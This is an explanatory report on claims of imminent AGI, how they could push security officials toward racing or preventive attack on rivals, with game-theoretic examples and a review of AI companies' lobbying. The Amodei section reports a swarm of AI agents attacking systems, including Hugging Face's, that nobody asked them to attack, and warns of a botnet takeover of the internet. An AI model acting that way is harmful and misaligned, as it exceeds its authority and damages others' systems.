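# Claims of Imminent AGI and How National Security Officials Perceive Threats

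## What is claimed about imminent AGI, and how it could reach security officials

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies, partly because they define the term differently. Executives at the leading American AI companies, some of their former staff and a number of outside forecasters say that AGI is a few years away or less. Many of them also say that whichever country builds it first will be able to dominate the rest. This second claim makes the forecasts relevant to people who plan wars, run intelligence agencies and advise presidents. These officials may come to feel that a decision on AI cannot wait, that their country has to stop a rival (in most American writing, China) before it builds AGI, or both.

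### The terms

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* uses a much stricter definition of AGI than the one above: a system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. A system could meet the looser definition years before it met this one, so anyone weighing a warning of "AGI by 2028" needs to know which definition the speaker is using.

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who expect it soon after AGI base this on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design the next generation of AI. They argue that a company that built an AI as good as a human software engineer could run a million copies and make a decade's worth of progress by the next morning. Since autumn 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the phrase in US government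 documents may not refer to superintelligence in this sense.

A short timeline is a forecast that AGI will arrive within a few years. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals. Neither implies the other. AGI could arrive in 2028 and spread so quickly that no large country gained much over any other, or it could arrive in 2045 and give one state a decisive advantage.

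Threat perception is an official's judgement of how much harm a rival or a technology could do, how likely that harm is and how soon it could come. The claim that AGI is near bears on how soon the harm could come, and the claim that it would give a decisive advantage bears on how great the harm could be. Urgency is the belief that a decision cannot wait, but officials who share that belief might want different things, such as buying computing power for the Pentagon, opening talks with Beijing or sabotaging a Chinese data centre.

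Preventive action aims to stop a rival from gaining power later, and it ranges from denying the rival technology to sabotage and military strikes. Preventive war is motivated by the fear of facing a stronger enemy later. Preemptive action means striking first in the belief that an attack is imminent. The two are easy to confuse when AGI is described as imminent. A rival may be close to building AGI without being about to attack, and a strike on its project would then be preventive.

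### Four versions of the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known early version of the claim in June 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) treats AGI by 2027 as plausible, and *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts superintelligence about one year after that. He argues that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", that China is still in the contest, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. The advantage would come from faster progress across science and technology, including weapons. He wanted the laboratories to guard their secrets and their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against foreign spies, and he predicted an industrial mobilisation that would raise American electricity production by tens of percent. Axios, in *Leopold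 Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), highlighted his prediction that superintelligence would become the country's most important national defence project.

Axios also quoted a forecast that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* recounts that American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of "distillation", which means using one model's output to train another. Distillation does not require access to the research behind the original model, so the accusations do not settle whether the forecast was right.

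In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented the claim as a story in *AI 2027*. They noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, called it a grave mistake to dismiss this as hype, and said they found superintelligence by the end of the decade strikingly plausible. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat its American competitors and a Chinese company, "DeepCent". In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, places the turning point in 2027, when coding agents become good enough to make a substantial difference to that research. *AI 2027* thus says explicitly that AGI is near, and uses the plot to suggest that it would be decisive,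 since a lead of a few months is worth racing for if research done by AI keeps widening it. The scenario forecasts what governments might do but does not give them a list of demands.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly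 reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's call to slow AI development was a change of position. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had held that slowing down was fundamentally impossible, since autocracies would carry on regardless. His plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His essay presents dangerous capabilities as near, rather than AGI by that name.

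The claim that AGI would be decisive appears in what Amodei says about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and would put projects tied to the Communist Party in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. To protect that lead, he asked governments to withhold advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. NDTV quotes him as wanting the lead to be "as large as possible". A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

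Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, makes the strongest claim that superintelligence is near and says the least about which country will win. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X on 22 November 2026, adding that what humanity does over the next year will matter greatly. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) traces his view to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a competition for American school mathematicians. This convinced Wang that raw intelligence was not the bottleneck. By his account, two years of work on the other shortcomings then produced today's coding, cyber and agent abilities. To surpass people in every field, he says, the models still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his conclusion that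 humanity could hardly keep control of unconstrained self-improvement and that the whole industry should leave its "default path", though he did not say what should replace it. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or suggest that government should intervene.

These writers argue at length, citing trends and incidents, that AGI is near, but they are more inclined to assume that a lead in it would be decisive. Bauschard challenges Amodei on this point, asking which capability the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as a good model, and the best model in September may be second-best in October. Some versions of the claim are more concrete. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre,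 2025) gives the example of an AI so good at finding holes in enemy cyber defences that its owner could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", though Mitre, a vice president at the research institute RAND, says only that AGI might provide such an advantage. Because the example specifies a capability and a target, an analyst can ask whether the target could defend itself.

### How far forecasts diverge

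Forecasters disagree about which decade AGI will arrive in. In July 2026, the prediction site Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), reported a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction. Those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of the two-decade gap therefore comes from different definitions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is among the forecasters who expect the fastest progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length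 of task an AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months, which is a rate of progress rather than an arrival date. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The abilities of current AI systems give the fast view some support. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can mount coordinated cyberattacks on their own. On 21 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Wang wrote his post the next day.

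### From a claim to a decision

A claim of imminent AGI has to go through several steps before it changes what a government does. Someone makes the claim, and an official hears it in testimony or a briefing, from a lobbyist, or on the news. The official believes it, at least enough to plan around it, and comes to feel that a decision cannot wait. Then the official, or a superior, chooses what to do. The process can fail at any step, and good evidence that one step happened is little evidence that the next one did.

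It is easiest to show that security officials have heard the claim that AGI is imminent. On 25 March 2025, Mitre asked a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. The claim also appears in military journals. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, argues that AGI could emerge within a decade and that winning the race to it demands a "techno-eschatological war philosophy". Its author has clearly heard and believed the claim, but the article doesn't show what generals think.

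It is harder to tell what officials believe from what they do. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, started a classified planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from Defense, State, Energy, Commerce and other agencies met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. Sullivan told TIME that he considered the darker view of AI risk "a distinct possibility". The meetings show that officials took AGI seriously as a contingency, but governments plan for many things they think unlikely, so the meetings do not establish that anyone in the room expected AGI by a given year.

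Officials can also push AI policy without believing that AGI is imminent. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought talk of an intelligence explosion was overblown. The plan did not mention AGI, but it gave AI companies many of the things they most wanted because the White House feared losing its technological lead to China, a fear that does not depend on AGI. Analysts therefore cannot assume that claims about AGI are the cause when Washington moves quickly on AI.

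### Whether the danger is a rival or the technology

The last link, the choice of action, depends heavily on which danger the official has learned to fear. Mitre's five problems show how different the dangers covered by the term "AGI" can be. AGI might give a state a wonder weapon, or shift the military balance more slowly as armed forces adopt it. In both cases, the danger is that a rival gets ahead. AGI might also help amateurs build dangerous weapons, or act on its own, beyond anyone's control. The fifth problem is that the race for AGI might make war more likely.

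If the danger is a rival, the remedies target that rival and favour speed. Anthropic, in a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, says that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Export controls, tighter secrecy, faster building at home and, at the extreme, preventive force all fit this fear.

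People who see the technology itself as the danger take the same short timeline as a reason for restraint at home and negotiation with China. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to rein in the AI laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Fithian wanted to stop training new frontier models immediately and to reach an agreement with China that would make the stop international. Neither proposal makes sense to someone who mainly worries that China will build AGI first.

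Real claims often mix the two, and Amodei's does so openly. He wants to slow down because the systems may escape control, but never by more than the lead over China. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing AI that may not obey anyone and then assuming that it will obey Beijing. But in the quoted passage, Amodei makes a more careful claim, that Chinese projects would risk losing control and could dominate democracies *even if* they avoided it. Officials may find this combination more alarming than either fear alone, because a rival with no plan to attack anyone still looks dangerous if it could lose control of its AI. Fear of the technology can then become one more reason to interfere with another country's laboratories.

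## Which parts of a claim could make prevention look necessary

An official who fears a Chinese AGI project still has to decide whether to act before it succeeds. Whether early action looks necessary depends on how soon AGI will arrive, how far it will shift the balance of power, how long the shift will last, who will get there first, and how the winner will treat everyone else. Warnings of imminent AGI tend not to separate these five points. Aschenbrenner says when AGI will arrive, how large the shift will be and why a Chinese victory would be dangerous, but he doesn't say who will win and is less clear about how long the advantage would last. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as writing that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", but this applies only until the others have it too.

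*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, it gives a decisive advantage to whoever controls it while competitors do not, national security depends on who controls it, and somebody else is racing. The case for attacking a rival also requires that the advantage last, since otherwise the lagging state could catch up, and that the attack succeed with consequences the attacker can accept.

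### Why a rival's promise may not be enough

Political scientists have a standard explanation for why a state might start a war to stop another from growing stronger. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is costly, two governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to go on treating its neighbour well, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is strong enough to demand better terms. The declining neighbour knows this and may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better.

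A declining state can have reason to start a preventive war if peace will get worse for it by more than the rising state can compensate for in advance. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive or mistaken, and even if the declining state does not expect an attack. If power shifts slowly, the two can adjust the terms a little every year. Large, sudden shifts are more dangerous, and many people expect AGI to cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AGI, and consider it particularly plausible if a country cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate the others.

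In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added uncertainty about whether a rival is arming to the account of preventive war. They argued that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in arms. The threat of preventive war deters investments that a rival can see, and peace holds. But a state that can hide its investment may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result only once it is complete. Its adversary knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence. Some of these attacks will hit states that were not arming, and Debs and Monteiro found that such mistakes become more likely as preventive war becomes more effective. They illustrated the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

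How well this fits AGI depends on what outsiders can see. Air forces can count planes and missiles, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often far off. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage similarly doubts that outside observers could tell whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think that energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity would reveal a superintelligence project. If they are right, a government is less likely to attack a project that does not exist. If Brundage is right, officials would have to rely on weaker evidence and could give too much weight to a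 company's announcement that AGI is close.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They use the looser definition of AGI, set aside whether engineers can build it, and ask how continued rapid progress towards it would affect international stability.

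Their framework has four variables:

- the character of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival looks, whether that means war or excessive demands once the rival is stronger

Three of the five parts of an AGI claim (how soon, how large and how lasting) describe the expected shift. The hostility of the winner falls under the last variable. Claims about AGI rarely mention whether an attack would work or what the attacker would lose, and AI executives have no special knowledge of either, so officials have to get those answers from military planners and intelligence agencies.

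Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, phrases this comparison in terms of preventive "attacks". An attack need not become a war, so a low probability of war does not imply that sabotage or a limited strike is equally unlikely.

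In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the study's finding that the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially so if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever develops and adopts AGI first. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the pressure to attack falls, because a state that is behind has time to catch up. Even leaders who expect the worst must also believe that force can prevent it without starting a general war that would ruin them anyway.

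The finding about monopolies should interest American officials in particular, since most of them expect their country to be ahead. Burdette and Demelash think the leader is more likely to attack the runner-up than a desperate runner-up is to attack the leader. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would be fighting from its strongest position and would no longer have to guess whether AGI mattered.

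### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 today, the following year's at 0.81, and so on, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war would permanently settle who gets it. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but that chance falls to 0.2 if the rival gets AGI next year. Let *q* be the official's estimate of the probability that the rival gets AGI next year.

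Suppose first that war reduces the declining state's payoff by 2, or two years' worth of the prize. If the state attacks now, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

If the declining state stays at peace, the rival can concede at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rival will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is still 3 without AGI but 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 with it. Peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − *q*), or 3.7 − 2.7*q*. Attacking is better if 3 is more than 3.7 − 2.7*q*, so *q* must be above 0.7/2.7, or about 26%.

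If war costs 3, attacking is worth 2. Once the rival has AGI, fighting would yield 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so the declining state would not fight and would get nothing. Peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 × (1 − *q*), or 2.8 − 1.8*q*, and attacking looks better only if the official puts the chance of the shift above about 44%. If war costs 4, attacking is worth 1, and the rival can match that by conceding this year's prize. At that cost or higher, attacking is never better than peace, whatever the official believes about AGI.

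Changing one feature at a time shows how much each part of the claim matters.

| Case | Value of war now | Value of peace | Attack pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 2 | 3 | 3.7 − 2.7*q* | 26% |
| War costs 3 | 2 | 2.8 − 1.8*q* | 44% |
| War costs 4 | 1 | 1.9 − 0.9*q* | never |
| War costs 2, but the odds fall only to 0.4 | 3 | 3.7 − 0.9*q* | 78% |
| War costs 2, but the odds return to 0.5 after one year | 3 | 3.7 − 0.27*q* | never |
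| War costs 2, and the attacker has AGI: its odds fall from 0.8 to 0.5 if the rival catches up | 6 | 6.4 − 2.7*q* | 15% |

If the shift in power is smaller, the official needs three times as much confidence to justify the attack. A one-year lead never justifies it, as long as the rival does not use that year to settle the dispute by force. An official who hears that China may reach AGI first should therefore ask how long its lead would last.

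The state that already has AGI needs the least confidence to justify attacking, even though its odds of winning would fall by the same 0.3. It starts from a stronger position, so it gives up more by waiting. Its cost of war would have to reach 7, rather than 4, before no level of confidence was enough. The example is far simpler than Burdette and Demelash's framework, but both imply that the same state is more likely to attack.

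The expected date of AGI also affects whether a state has reason to attack now. Suppose that war costs 2 and the official is sure that AGI cannot arrive until the year after next. The declining state can then accept a concession this year and still attack next year at even odds. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, while attacking now is worth 3, so a concession of only 0.3 would make waiting as good as war. A distant threat gives a state no reason to attack yet, however large it is. A claim that AGI is imminent can convince an official who already believes in the danger that this is the last chance to act.

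### What nuclear weapons do to the cost

The United States and China can destroy each other's cities, and that loss would far exceed the value of any prize over four years. Suppose that a conventional war brings a loss of 2 and a nuclear exchange would add 20, twice the value of the entire prize. A 5% chance of nuclear retaliation raises the expected loss to 3, so the official has to be 44% sure of the shift to justify an attack. A 10% chance raises it to 4, and an attack is not worthwhile however sure the official is. Even the state with an AGI monopoly would hold back if it put the chance of retaliation at 25%.

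Some people who call AGI decisive argue that it would remove this threat, for example by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence reliable. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon replies that a disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right at the first attempt, and nobody could test it beforehand. The defender could multiply decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose its moves at random. Even if missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

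Fearon also doubts that economic growth driven by AGI would give a state much power over a nuclear-armed opponent. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares past conflict between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by risking escalation. In such an auction, how much each side cares about the stakes matters at least as much as strength. He concludes that neither a decisive weapon nor a general shift in power is likely enough to warrant intensive arms racing or an attack.

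This argument is strong against the claim that AGI would let one great power conquer another, but weaker where the stakes are smaller. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, though he thinks defenders could adapt. He also has little to say to someone who expects superintelligence to have powers that nobody can foresee. If it might have any ability that the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on superintelligence everywhere, and racing to build it first would make little sense. Rendall and colleagues object that officials should not discount a threat just because it is hard to conceive of. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

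Officials may also attack because they wrongly believe that a rival will soon be able to disarm them. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology. Officials may also underestimate the consequences of attacking. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government could persuade itself that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres would stay limited. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over an apparently harmless activity, but note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if the other side's leading AI systems were plainly improving themselves at an explosive rate.

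Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into three. A state can harden or hide its AGI projects, so that an attack looks likely to fail. It can threaten retaliation, although this works poorly against sabotage or a cyberattack that nobody can trace. Or it can offer transparency or shared technology, so that the rival has less to fear from leaving the project alone. Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. It puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would instead rely on vulnerability, with each state deterring the others' bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

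### Why a short timeline is ambiguous

How an official responds to a short timeline depends on which country they expect to build AGI first. A government that expects to be first has reason to hurry and protect its lead, while one that expects to be second has reason to stop the leader. Two governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast of AGI in 2028, and one government could change its mind when a new model came out.

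A short timeline also makes prevention harder to prepare. Planners have to find the right laboratories and data centres, gain access to their networks, win allies' support and prepare for retaliation. Export controls take time to hold back a rival that has already stockpiled chips. If AGI is a year away, an official may conclude that slower, safer measures will come too late. The remaining options would be to take faster, more dangerous measures or to accept that the rival will have AGI and prepare for it.

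Contributors to the Perry World House volume disagree about whether a faster race to AGI is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps puts most of the danger in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might make their expectations more consistent, but this depends on transparency, and competition gives both sides a reason to hide their capabilities. Brundage thinks the pace itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Fearon says his argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, but he finds it plausible that shorter timelines would create greater risks of panicked responses.

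### When racing stops being the obvious choice

Officials who feel that AGI is urgent are more likely to speed up their own country's work than to attack someone else's. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the decision whether to speed up. Two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

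A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, accelerating is no longer dominant, and mutual restraint becomes stable.

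With illustrative values of 10 for *A*, 4 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The countries still race if the shared loss *c* is 1, while a loss of 2 makes restraint possible but not certain. Once one country accelerates, the other suffers *c* whatever it does, so it has every reason to accelerate too. Each therefore needs a way to check what the other is doing.

The two parts of Amodei's argument have opposite effects here. His warning that whoever leads in AI could dominate the others raises *A* − *B*, while his warning that systems could escape control raises *c*. An official who remembers only the first warning will see a reason to race.

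Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries earn something from ordinary progress: *C* each if both hold back, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

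A short timeline means a small *p*. If *p* drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the multiplier on the left rises from about 0.11 to 1, so the expected results of AGI itself count for more than the income from ordinary progress. A shorter timeline makes restraint harder to sustain if the gain from being first exceeds the shared cost, and easier if the shared cost is larger, because the bracket is then negative. Telling officials that AGI is close therefore strengthens whichever view of its dangers and rewards they already hold.

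The model has clear limits, many of which Abraham and colleagues list. It treats the countries as identical, gives them the same information and assumes that AGI will certainly arrive. It leaves out any possible advantage of coming second. Neither country can attack the other, so the model can explain a race but not a preventive war. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate on the way to AGI, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

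### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind a race and argue that they count against it. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this, then China has to regard an American project as a threat to its survival. That gives it a reason to attack before the project is complete. (They call such an attack preemptive, though it would be preventive.)

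They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which they think is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or China might decide not to risk a war because it thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race, but the race would then have to be so close that nobody had time for safety.

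They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. In their table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, being left behind 0, and a race between both 1 each. A state that trusts the other to hold back should therefore hold back too. But they also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. The advice to cooperate therefore depends on whether each government can verify what the other is doing, and on how likely it thinks the other is to race.

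This argument works best against people who are sure that AGI would be decisive. An official who expects it to be valuable but not decisive has less reason to race or to fear that a race would provoke an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and question the advantage itself. In their first table, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a race between both 2 and being left behind 0. After adding up the risks, they lower the value of a mutual race to 1. With that change alone, racing is still the better choice, because it is worth 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore needs two further arguments, that a country can influence whether its rival races and that the winner's prize may be smaller than it looks.

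They doubt that being one step ahead in AI would be enough for a country to dominate its rival. It might need to be fifteen levels of capability ahead, and such a lead would be hard to build. Catching up may be cheaper than pushing the frontier forward, and a competitor can learn from the leader's models or steal them. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most capable states. They accept that a country could still gain a large lead from AI that makes AI research much more efficient.

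Theft may make preventive attack less tempting, since a rival that can copy the leader's work has less need to destroy it. Katzke and Futerman identify a problem with plans like Aschenbrenner's to lock down the laboratories. The lead may not last if spies can get in, but keeping them out gives China a stronger reason to use force.

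## Checking what the speaker stands to gain

Many of the people who tell officials that AGI is close run companies that governments regulate, buy from and protect against foreign rivals. They may be sincere and correct. Officials still need to know what these people stand to gain, because a company that profits from a warning might give it whether or not it was true.

### What to ask

Four questions cover most of an audit:

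- Who pays the speaker, through salary, shares, grants or contracts?
- Which government decision is pending when the speaker gives the warning?
- What does the speaker use the Chinese threat to ask for?
- Does the speaker say the same thing when it is expensive to say it?

The question about money applies to outsiders as well as executives. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on the AI boom he had predicted. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that Elon Musk generously funded the Future of Life Institute, which called in March 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. Musk started his own AI company that year.

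Public records help with the other questions. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, has posted online 10,068 responses to the White House's 2025 request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Anyone can compare what a company wrote about China with what it requested in the same response.

### Facebook's prepared answer

Technology companies were citing China against domestic regulation before most officials had heard of AGI. On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after a data leak had put the company in crisis, and an Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes the reply he had ready if a senator proposed splitting up the company, which was that American technology companies were a key asset and "break up strengthens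 Chinese companies".

Senator Lindsey Graham asked Mark Zuckerberg whether Facebook was a monopoly but did not press him on a break-up, so Zuckerberg did not use his prepared reply on the subject, according to News Sniffer's *Mark Zuckerberg's Own Data Disclosed After Senate Hearing*. He did tell the senators that Chinese internet companies were a "strategic and competitive threat". Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* describes this as surprising, because he was known for conciliatory gestures towards Beijing and had posed for photographs with President Xi Jinping and the head of China's internet regulator.

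The reply might have been correct, since a smaller Facebook might have competed less well abroad. It was also convenient for Facebook, because it gave senators a reason not to break up the company that was unrelated to how it had treated its users' data.

### What companies asked for in March 2025

On 13 March, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its advice on the Action Plan. In one sentence of its opening paragraph, it told officials that the American AI industry was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The 2030 date also appears in a 2017 plan, cited by Abiri (2025) in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, in which China's State Council aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by that year. That goal concerns AI in general, but OpenAI set it beside a claim about AGI.

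OpenAI used the threat to support a long list of requests. Citing 781 AI bills before state legislatures that year, it asked that companies joining a voluntary federal partnership be exempt from state rules on the security of the most advanced models, known as frontier models. It wanted to keep training models on copyrighted work under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was defending copyright lawsuits at the time, and it asked the government to monitor litigation and weigh in. It also sought tax credits and loans for data centres, faster permits, quicker security approval for its products, and federal money for custom national security models.

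Few of these requests depend on AGI being near. OpenAI would want fair use and faster federal approval even if AGI were thirty years away. Officials can test any such argument by asking whether the company would still want the policy if AGI were far off.

A week earlier, Anthropic (2025) had predicted that "powerful AI", which it defined as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work through a task for days or weeks, could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It asked for export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for sale to China, and for agreements with other countries to stop smuggling. It wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, and said Washington should require developers, including Anthropic, to run such tests if evidence showed critical risks to national security. It also proposed that agencies identify everywhere federal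 employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to that work. This would create an enormous market for companies that sell AI.

Google and Amazon spoke more generally of competition and leadership.

| Company and date | Claim about China or competition | Policy sought |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, April 2018 | A break-up would strengthen Chinese companies | No break-up |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | China is advancing its efforts to build powerful AI with military uses | Tighter chip controls, federal testing of models, better security at laboratories, 50 gigawatts of new power, more government use of AI |
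| OpenAI, March 2025 | China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and the American lead is narrowing | Relief from state laws, fair use, access to more foreign markets, help with energy and data centres, government contracts |
| Google, March 2025 | A "global AI competition" is under way, and policy will decide it | Federal law that overrides state rules on frontier models, looser export rules |
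| Amazon, 2025 | The United States needs energy and data centres to keep its global leadership | Federal law that overrides state rules, faster permits, research on testing models |
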